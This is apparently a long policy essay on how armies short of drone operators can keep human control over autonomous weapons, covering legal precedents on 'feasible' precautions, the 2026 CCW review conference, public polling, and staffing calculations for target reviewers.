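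Some authorities support part of that argument. The American military manual allows commanders to consider how much time, resources or money a precaution would take. In 2000 a committee reviewed NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia for the prosecutor of the UN war crimes tribunal, and described the duty to verify targets as "high but not absolute". It said commanders and aircrews should have some discretion over which available resources to use. Under a manual on air warfare that a group of experts drew up at Harvard in 2009, armed forces have no specific obligation to use precision-guided weapons. If an army may save its guided bombs for the attacks where they matter most, perhaps it may do the same with its operators.

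Yet much of the reply to this argument is in the same texts. According to the Harvard manual, an army that cannot meet its obligations without precision weapons must use them or find another lawful way to attack. A lack of operators would presumably limit an army in the same way. The Yugoslavia committee also said that a commander must set up an effective system for gathering and evaluating information about targets. An army that assigns one person to examine everything fifty drones find has arguably failed in that duty even before it launches them.

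The closest precedent concerns inexperienced personnel rather than a shortage of them. In June 1998 Eritrean aircraft dropped cluster bombs near a school in the Ethiopian town of Mekele and killed dozens of civilians. A claims commission in The Hague accepted that the pilots and the people who programmed the aircraft's computers had very little experience, and that they might have loaded the wrong target data. In 2004 it still held Eritrea liable for not taking all feasible precautions. A state that puts barely trained operators in charge of autonomous drones could expect to be held liable too.

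An army at war may not have chosen its shortage, though. The commander of a brigade that lost most of its drone operators last week cannot recruit and train new ones by tonight. In a criminal trial, a court would probably ask what a reasonable commander would have done with the people who were left. The state has a weaker excuse because it decides how many operators to train, how many drones each one supervises and what a drone does when it loses its link. The state might therefore be liable for an attack even if the commander is not guilty of a crime.

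The commander could still launch fewer drones, wait for an operator to become free, or call off the attack. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and interprets the laws of war, accepts in its 1987 commentary on Protocol I that people who plan attacks have to rely on information from others and cannot know every target personally. But the commentary also says that if they have even a slight doubt, they must ask for more information and, if necessary, order further reconnaissance. Some governments wanted the interpretation of "feasible" to take account of the success of military operations. The commentary calls this too broad because attackers could use it to neglect their humanitarian duties.

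The word "feasible" also limits only the effort an attacker must put into checking. The ban on attacking civilians has no such limit, and Protocol I requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. So a lack of operators might justify a 20-second check of a tank on an open road, where 20 seconds are enough, but not an attack on the van outside the farmhouse after 20 seconds if nobody can yet tell who is using it.

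Calling off an attack can also lead to deaths. If an assault group is crossing a field towards a trench, the soldiers in the trench may die while ten drones wait for one operator. But where civilians left long ago, a quick look is usually enough to identify the group, so the army has little need to use the shortage as an excuse for less control. It needs that excuse most in a village where soldiers and civilians are mixed together, but a hurried check is most likely to leave doubt there, so the law gives the army the least freedom to attack.

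Unmanned weapons may also raise the standard of care the law requires. Marco Sassòli, a professor of international law in Geneva, argued in 2014 that a robot can wait to fire until the last and most suitable moment because it has no life of its own to protect. An operator in a cellar 15 kilometres away has much less reason to skip a second look at the target than a pilot under anti-aircraft fire. But if software became better than tired operators at recognising civilians, the duty to keep civilian harm low could favour letting the software decide.

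The American law professor Michael Schmitt, replying in 2013 to critics of autonomous weapons, argued that the weapons are not unlawful in themselves and that users can apply the legal rules when deciding where and when to send them. His argument was about the weapons rather than shortages of people, but a shortage doesn't change what a commander needs to know. An attack can be lawful only if the commander knows enough before launch to be confident that everything the drone could attack is a lawful target.

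Cost is a poor excuse for skipping the final human decision, because a minute of an operator's time is cheap. Jamming is a better excuse, since no number of operators can approve a target once the link is lost. But the army knew before launch that the link might fail, and it could have set the drone to crash or turn back if it did. No court seems to have ruled on a shortage of drone operators yet, so these arguments rely on related cases.

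The ICRC would prefer general rules to case-by-case arguments about feasibility. Since 2021 it has urged states to ban autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand or predict, and to restrict the rest. If states accepted such a ban, an army could not cite a shortage of operators to justify using an autonomous drone to attack soldiers.

### How "negotiate" became "elaborate" in Geneva

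Most states at the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which ended on 21 November 2026, wanted a treaty of that kind. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. According to the legal news site Jurist, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. But the CCW's 128 members decide by consensus, so a single state can block a decision.

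A detailed account of the week comes from Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Løvold favours a treaty, and some of what he reports about the closed meetings is hearsay. By his account, the text became weaker in stages:

| Time | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; a "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments" |
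| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument", including prohibitions and restrictions |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and insisted that Moscow had not authorised its delegation to agree to any negotiations. By then the word "negotiate" mattered less than the dispute over it suggested, because supporters of a treaty had already dropped the requirement that the result be binding. Even the 2:00 version would have allowed a document with no legal force.

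Under the final text, a group of government experts will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend either a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this "a significant step forward", according to Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate.

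The vague wording does not rule out a treaty. In 2002 the CCW's members agreed to negotiate an "instrument" on unexploded munitions left behind after wars, and a year later they adopted a binding protocol. But there was less opposition from major powers then than there is now. Any state that dislikes the experts' draft in 2028 can block it. South Korea also plans to start testing its new border guard units in October 2027, well before the experts finish.

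Russia and the United States opposed a treaty for different stated reasons. The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia objected to the procedure and argued that existing law already governs these weapons. No state gives a shortage of soldiers as a reason in either account of the conference. Jurist mentions a 2024 Russian paper that called for the talks to balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Those interests could include the need to replace missing soldiers, but this is a guess. South Korea's government discusses its lack of recruits openly at home, so diplomats may see little to gain from raising the subject in front of their adversaries.

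States that want a treaty could write one outside the CCW, without Russia and the United States, as others did when they banned anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Like an autonomous weapon, a mine attacks without a person choosing its victim, and it helps a small number of soldiers guard a long border. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the mine ban, citing the threat from Russia. A state with too few soldiers might likewise leave a ban on autonomous weapons if it came to expect an invasion.

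### What the public accepts

Public opinion has a small place in the law. Protocol I says that in cases no treaty covers, people remain protected by custom, the principles of humanity and "the dictates of public conscience". Campaigners cite this passage, known as the Martens clause, against autonomous weapons. Lawyers disagree about whether the clause can make a weapon unlawful by itself, and polls are at best a rough guide to public conscience.

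The best recent evidence is a survey reported in *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026). In January 2026 the polling company Ipsos questioned 9,000 people online, 1,000 each in the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Taiwan and five European Union countries (Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Finland). Respondents rated six military uses of AI on a scale from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). Three uses did not involve killing, such as recommending safe evacuation routes. The other three were identifying targets for air strikes, suggesting attack options during combat, and a defence system that "automatically detects and destroys enemy units on the battlefield without human intervention".

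People in every country preferred to keep a person involved, and rated the automatic system lowest of the six. Its average rating fell below 4, the middle of the scale, only in the United Kingdom, where it was 3.89. In the other eight countries, the average response was neutral or leaned slightly towards acceptance.

Jungherr and colleagues also asked respondents whether they thought machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. This moral objection had almost no association with support for the six uses taken together (−0.02 on a standardised scale), and an association of −0.17 with support for the automatic system alone. The belief that AI benefits society was much more strongly associated with support for that system (0.74). People who considered AI risky were also somewhat more supportive, perhaps because they thought it too dangerous to let only their country's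 rivals have such powerful weapons.

The wording makes it hard to isolate the effect of removing the person, because the automatic system differs from the other uses in its task as well as its autonomy. It is also defensive, and "enemy units" could mean drones, tanks or soldiers. A question about a drone that hunts people would probably get lower ratings. The survey therefore provides less clear support for a ban on autonomous attacks against people than campaigners might want, but it does not show that the public would accept such attacks.

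The sample did not include Ukraine, Russia, Israel, South Korea or Japan, where the shortage argument matters most. Of the countries surveyed, Finland and Taiwan come closest, since each has a much larger, threatening neighbour. The question also did not mention staffing, and people who want a human to approve each strike might answer differently if the alternative were conscripting their children.

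## How can an army with few operators keep people in control?

An army short of operators does not have to choose between leaving its drones on the ground and letting them pick their own targets. It can move its pilots, automate the flying, set limits before launch, or protect the time of the people who review targets. These arrangements differ in how much labour they save, what they leave to a person and how they fail:

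| Arrangement | Labour saved | What a person still decides | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote operation from the rear | Little, unless launch sites share pilots | Every target | The link goes down |
| Automated transit | Most of the pilot's time on long flights | Every target | The pilot arrives knowing too little, or many drones arrive at once |
| Limits set before launch | Nearly all of the pilot's time | Area, time and type of target | Things change after launch |
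| Caps on alerts | None | Every target that reaches a reviewer | Software hides important targets, or commanders lift the cap |
| Audits of approvals | None, and they take some | Whether the review works | Units learn to pass the audit |

### Flying from the rear

Lasar's Group first launched a bomber by remote control in May 2022, according to LB.ua, and other Ukrainian units now fly much larger drones this way. *Inside the Ukrainian drone unit controlling Russian-occupied Crimea's highways* (Farrell, 2026) describes a crew in southern Ukraine launching the Zozulia, an attack drone the size of a small car, from a catapult. The crew shelters in a dugout, and a pilot who could be anywhere in the country flies the drone through satellite internet. Ukraine uses drones like this against targets about 35 to 300 kilometres behind the front.

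Zagorodnyuk (2026) argues in *The New Revolution in Military Affairs* that long-range drones, though often described as cheap cruise missiles, differ from them because a pilot with live video can look around and switch to another target. A long flight is therefore no longer a good reason to leave the choice of target to software.

Operators can now also fly interceptor drones remotely. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Shoots Down Russian Drones From Miles Away* (2026) reports what a former minister called the first confirmed remote interception of a Shahed, on 24 March. Pakhnyuk's *Ukraine first to scale remotely operated interceptor drones, defense minister says* (2026) reports that more than ten manufacturers had added remote control to their interceptors by late April. In a demonstration that month, one manufacturer flew an interceptor from more than 2,000 kilometres away.

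Moving the pilot doesn't save labour by itself. Militarnyi's *Ukraine Uses Remote Control System for Drone Interceptors* notes that technical crews still have to assemble the drones and prepare them at the launch site. An interceptor team that Euromaidan Press visited had a pilot, a navigator and a sapper, who handles the explosives. If the interceptor misses, the pilot has to fly it back so that somebody can disarm it by hand, which requires a person on site even if the pilot is in Lviv.

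An army can keep people in control with fewer pilots if launch sites share them. The interceptor maker Wild Hornets says that remote control lets an experienced crew cover up to 100 kilometres instead of about 20. Suppose that ten sites each need a pilot for one hour in ten, at random times. Stationing a pilot at every site would take ten pilots, while a shared pool of three would be too small only 1.3 percent of the time. But Russia often attacks many places in the same night, and if all ten sites needed a pilot at once, the pool would be seven short.

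### When the satellite link goes down

Remote pilots depend on whoever runs the satellites that link them to their drones. At the end of 2025, Russia attached antennas for Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, to drones that could strike up to 80 kilometres behind the front, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Meduza's *Russia was never supposed to have Starlink* (2026) reports that Russia used such drones against trains and a main supply road in the Donbas. SpaceX responded with a speed limit of 90 kilometres an hour for terminals in Ukraine, and on 5 February 2026 it cut off terminals that were not registered there.

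Most Ukrainian users had registered in time, according to OSW (2026), a Polish think tank. Russian troops relied mainly on older means of communication for several days, but by 9 February Russia was delivering large numbers of its own satellite terminals to the front. The Insider's *No connection* reports that after the cut-off, Ukraine retook more than 200 square kilometres in its most successful offensive since the summer of 2023. Russia's loss of Starlink probably helped, though it is hard to say how much.

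Ukraine had the same problem in October, when SpaceX restricted terminals at the front and slowed the drones that used them, according to two Ukrainian advisers quoted in Meduza's *Ukrainian military says SpaceX restricted Starlink terminals without warning* (2026). Commanders reported lost drones and disrupted missions, according to AP's *What to know about Starshield and why its disruption rattled Ukraine’s forces* (2026). Sources cited by Banco and Slattery (2026) in *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* say the order to limit Starshield, the military version of Starlink, came from inside the White House. More operators would not have solved the problem, because they would have used the same satellites.

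A remotely piloted drone that loses its link is unlikely to attack something nobody chose, but lost links give commanders a reason to let software finish the attack. To keep people in control, an army needs another way to reach its drones. The regiment that flies the Zozulia pairs some of its other attack drones with a reconnaissance drone that relays their radio signals. An army could also keep a few pilots near the launch sites, but it would then save less labour by sharing pilots.

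### Software flies and a person decides

Automating the journey saves much more pilot time. In the five-bomber raid calculated earlier, it cut that time by 93 percent while a person still lined up every strike.

But a pilot who takes over near the target hasn't seen what happened on the way. Yuriy-Phoenix, who runs pilot training at Lasar's Group, describes noticing rocket launches during a flight and passing on their location. A pilot who watches the whole flight might also notice civilians leaving a village that the drone is about to attack.

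One remedy is for software to summarise the journey. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) gives the example of the Bluebottle, an unmanned Australian boat that patrols the ocean by itself. A remote operator takes over when it has to avoid a collision or needs other oversight. The boat's log can condense the uneventful hours and highlight changes. Before an attack, a drone could similarly show its pilot 30 seconds of footage, although software would choose which 30 seconds to show.

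If jamming blocks the pilot's link to the drone at the target, people can control the attack only through the orders they gave before launch.

### Orders given before launch

Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, proposes that commanders write an "advance control directive" for periods when they cannot intervene. The directive would describe what the machine can do, the terrain and weather it can handle, the missions it may carry out and the risks the commander accepts. It would also divide responsibility between the manufacturer, who designed the machine's functions, and the commander, who authorised its behaviour. The machine would keep records for later review.

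Before signing, the commander would work through simulations with lawyers, engineers and other specialists. They would slow down a fast engagement to examine each decision, and speed up a patrol that lasts for weeks. Devitt argues that commanders can take responsibility for the result only if they are fully informed and choose freely. A commander who signs because the brigade has no pilots left might not be choosing freely.

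Writing a directive takes many hours, but people can do the work before the battle and far from it, and one directive might cover hundreds of flights. The limits it sets matter a great deal. A rough estimate of the danger to civilian vehicles is

mistaken attacks per flight = civilian vehicles per km² per hour × area × hours × chance that the software mistakes one for a target

Suppose that one civilian vehicle appears in every five square kilometres each hour, and that the software mistakes 5 percent of civilian vehicles for military vehicles but only 0.5 percent for tanks.

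| Area | Time | Permitted targets | Mistaken attacks per 1,000 flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km² | 1 hour | Any military vehicle | 100 |
| 10 km² | 1 hour | Tanks only | 10 |
| 2 km² | 20 minutes | Any military vehicle | 7 |
| 2 km² | 20 minutes | Tanks only | Fewer than 1 |

The rates are invented, but the effects of the limits multiply, so tightening all three reduces the danger far more than tightening one. The time limit should run from when somebody last looked at the area. With tighter limits, each drone also finds fewer real targets, so the army may have to launch more drones.

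Devitt took the idea from medicine, where patients write advance care directives about the treatment they want if they can no longer decide. Devitt cites extensive evidence that these directives often fail to improve the outcomes that matter, because a patient's condition changes quickly and it is very hard to discuss every possibility in advance. Devitt replies that engineers can restrict a machine to a few functions, and that it will not deviate from what was agreed beforehand. But this is also dangerous, because if a school bus drives into the area, a person might call off the attack for a reason nobody had thought to write down, while the machine could continue.

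A directive therefore makes it clearer who is responsible, but it doesn't let anyone change the outcome after launch. It makes the most sense where little can change, such as against ships in an otherwise empty stretch of sea, and the least in an inhabited village. Devitt argues only that a justified use of autonomous weapons should have a directive, and does not endorse any particular use.

### Caps on alerts and audits of approvals

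An army that still has people review each target can limit how many targets they receive. GPB, an American public broadcaster, visited a command post where one duty officer was watching 16 to 18 drone feeds. If he divided his attention equally, each feed would get less than four seconds a minute. The pilots were watching too, so he was not the only check, but he could hardly have examined every target himself.

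The Cipher Brief recommends a cap on the number of priority alerts one person can receive in a given time. It also recommends software that removes duplicates, sorts the rest by urgency, and gives its reasons and confidence. Avengers' 12,000 objects a week come to about 71 an hour. With a cap of 20 an hour, each reviewer has three minutes per object, and four reviewers on duty at a time can cover them all. If the software removes a third of the objects as duplicates, three are enough.

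With only two reviewers, 31 of the 71 objects go unexamined. Because of the cap, the shortage of people leads to missed targets instead of hurried approvals. This protects human control only if unexamined targets are not attacked. A commander under pressure might raise the cap during an assault, or let the software act on targets the reviewers have not reached. The software's ranking also determines which targets nobody reviews.

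The Cipher Brief also recommends that armies treat approval rates near 100 percent under heavy load as a warning, and regularly check how often people overrule the software. A perfect approval record is more worrying the longer it gets. If software is wrong 5 percent of the time, there is a 36 percent chance that 20 suggestions in a row contain no errors (0.95²⁰). For 200 suggestions the chance is about one in 30,000, so a reviewer who approved them all has almost certainly missed at least one error.

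The army can also use the rejection rate to calculate the minimum rate of errors that reviewers miss. If 5 percent of suggestions are wrong and reviewers reject 1 percent, the wrong suggestions they approve make up at least 4 percent of the total, even if every rejection was correct. This calculation requires an independent estimate of the software's error rate, for example from a second team that examines a sample without time pressure.

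Reviewers who know that approving every target looks suspicious might reject a few at random. A better audit would add test images with known answers, much as airports insert fake images of weapons into X-ray scans to see whether screeners notice. A reviewer who catches 18 of 20 false targets is checking carefully, whatever the overall approval rate. But the tests take time, and a short-handed unit will be tempted to drop them first.

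### Finding more people

Remote operation also lets an army recruit from a wider group of people. A pilot in Lviv does not have to carry batteries to a trench or run from an attack drone, so a veteran who has lost a leg could do the job. There seems to be no public count of how many of the 55,000 women in Ukraine's military posts, or how many wounded veterans, fly drones. The Christian Science Monitor's *War on a budget* described men and women training together on a course in Kyiv in 2023. By then more than 30 schools belonged to the government's drone programme, compared with a handful of piloting schools in 2014.

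Age seems to matter less than one might expect. Phoenix, an instructor, says some people fly better at 35 than others do at 20. He thinks reconnaissance suits people who prefer slow, analytical work. But one instructor's experience doesn't show how well people in their fifties would do.

Wider recruitment helps least with interceptors, where Ukraine badly needs people. Pervak (2026) reports for Radio Svoboda that the country's air defence forces are 25 percent short of personnel. Romanenko (2026) reports in *Ukraine's Air Force explains rate of Shahed UAV interception* that many crews in a new branch for close air defence were still in training in April and lacked equipment. *Interceptor Training and Employment* (2026), a paper on training for the U.S. Army, recommends giving a broad group of soldiers access to stabilised drones, which are easy to fly. FPV pilots need more screening and practice,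 and interceptor pilots need even more.

New drone pilots take time to become useful. In Ukraine's 4th Heavy Brigade, the average pilot flies under supervision for about three months before handling most missions alone, according to Kyiv Post's *So Where Does Ukraine Get So Many ‘Ace’ Drone Pilots From?*. Training also takes experienced pilots away from combat. Instructors at Lasar's Group teach for a month and then fly combat missions for two months.

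Reviewing targets may be a better job for many of these recruits, since it requires no flying. An infantryman wounded after a year at the front probably knows better than a new pilot what a supply run or a medical evacuation looks like. That knowledge would help him disagree with the software. South Korea's plan to train every conscript on drones could also give it a reserve of people for this job.

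A national pool of reviewers could serve whichever brigade is busiest, as long as the communications link holds. Fedorov has said that interceptor operators can work from abroad, but a host country might not want people directing attacks in another country's war from its territory.

### When individual approval costs lives

Some people think that in air defence, supervising weapons saves more lives than approving each shot, as The Cipher Brief argued about the Octopus interceptor. Russia's attacks have become larger and faster. Ukraine shot down more than 900 drones of various types in one day this year, according to Militarnyi. Some Russian drones now have jet engines. At 500 kilometres an hour, such a drone covers 30 kilometres in 3.6 minutes, while a propeller-driven Shahed takes ten minutes.

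In December 2026 Mykhailo Drapatyi, Ukraine's commander-in-chief, said his forces were shooting down 80 percent of Russia's jet-powered drones. He called the remaining 20 percent "a bloody awful situation for us" (Fenbert 2026, *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*).

A mistaken attack also does unusually little harm here. If software attacks a decoy, the army loses an interceptor worth a few thousand dollars, but if a reviewer is ten seconds late, a drone may hit an apartment block. The serious danger is to crewed aircraft, like the two that Patriot batteries shot down in 2003. An army can reduce this danger by keeping its own aircraft out of the area and restricting the software to objects of a certain size and speed. But Ukraine also uses planes and helicopters to hunt drones, so it cannot simply close the sky to crewed aircraft.

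This is a good argument for supervision when the targets have nobody aboard and time is very short. Drapatyi's figure does not prove that approvals cause the losses, because drones also get through when radar misses them or a region has too few interceptors or crews. Euronews' *Ukraine improves drone interception rates despite Starlink disruptions* (2026) reports that some units had already reached about 80 percent in October, and that the satellite restrictions had exposed Ukraine's dependence on American technology.

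Supporters of supervision would still require a person to decide in other cases. The Cipher Brief recommends that a person approve each slow, high-stakes decision and each one with political or ethical weight, where people "should remain the real bottleneck". For each type of mission, it calls for a short statement of the person's role, the reasons for it, and the trade-offs in speed, survivability and escalation risk. Long-range strikes and attacks on people in a village would presumably need approval. Even in air defence, a supervisor would watch the system and be able to stop it.

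### How many reviewers does a unit need?

A commander can check in advance whether a unit has enough people to approve each attack:

reviewers on duty = targets per hour × minutes per target / working minutes per reviewer per hour

Suppose a brigade expects 30 possible engagements an hour, each needs at least three minutes of review, and a reviewer can concentrate for 45 minutes in every hour. The brigade then needs 30 × 3 / 45 = 2 reviewers on duty. Filling each position day and night takes about five people, as at the sentry post, so the brigade needs about ten reviewers in total.

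Two reviewers are still a bare minimum, because targets do not arrive evenly. If targets appear at random and some take longer to review, standard queueing formulas give an average wait of almost four minutes, even if neither reviewer takes a break. A third reviewer cuts the wait to about half a minute. For moving targets, a third reviewer may be more useful than several extra drones.

If an assault raises the number of targets to 120 an hour, the brigade needs eight reviewers on duty but has four, who can handle only 60 targets. It could halve the review time to 90 seconds, but if three minutes was the minimum, the approvals would become a formality, so the brigade has to cut something other than review time.

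The brigade gives up fewer targets if it sorts them and reviews the easy ones first. Suppose 80 of the 120 targets each hour are armoured vehicles on open ground, which take one minute each to review, and 40 are vans or buildings, which take five. Four reviewers have 180 working minutes an hour. They can check all the armoured vehicles in 80 minutes and use the other 100 on 20 of the harder cases. The brigade then gives up 20 targets an hour instead of 60. It can also stop sending drones to places where most targets would be hard cases, which also saves the crews work.

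In air defence the army cannot reduce the number of targets, and the deadline matters more than the hourly total. For a group of drones that arrives all at once, the formula becomes

reviewers on duty = targets × seconds per target / seconds available

If each approval takes 15 seconds and 30 Shaheds arrive together, defenders with five minutes to decide need two reviewers (30 × 15 / 300 = 1.5, rounded up). If 30 jet drones leave them only 30 seconds, they need 15 reviewers. A control centre with two reviewers could approve each interception in the first attack but only four of the 30 in the second. For the jet drones, it could instead approve all the interceptions with one decision, limited to fast objects in one sector for the next few minutes, and keep a supervisor ready to stop the interceptors.

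An army could require this calculation from any unit that wants to stop approving targets individually. A centre that needs 15 reviewers for half a minute has a good case for stopping. If a centre needs two reviewers for the Shaheds and has only one, the army should find it another.
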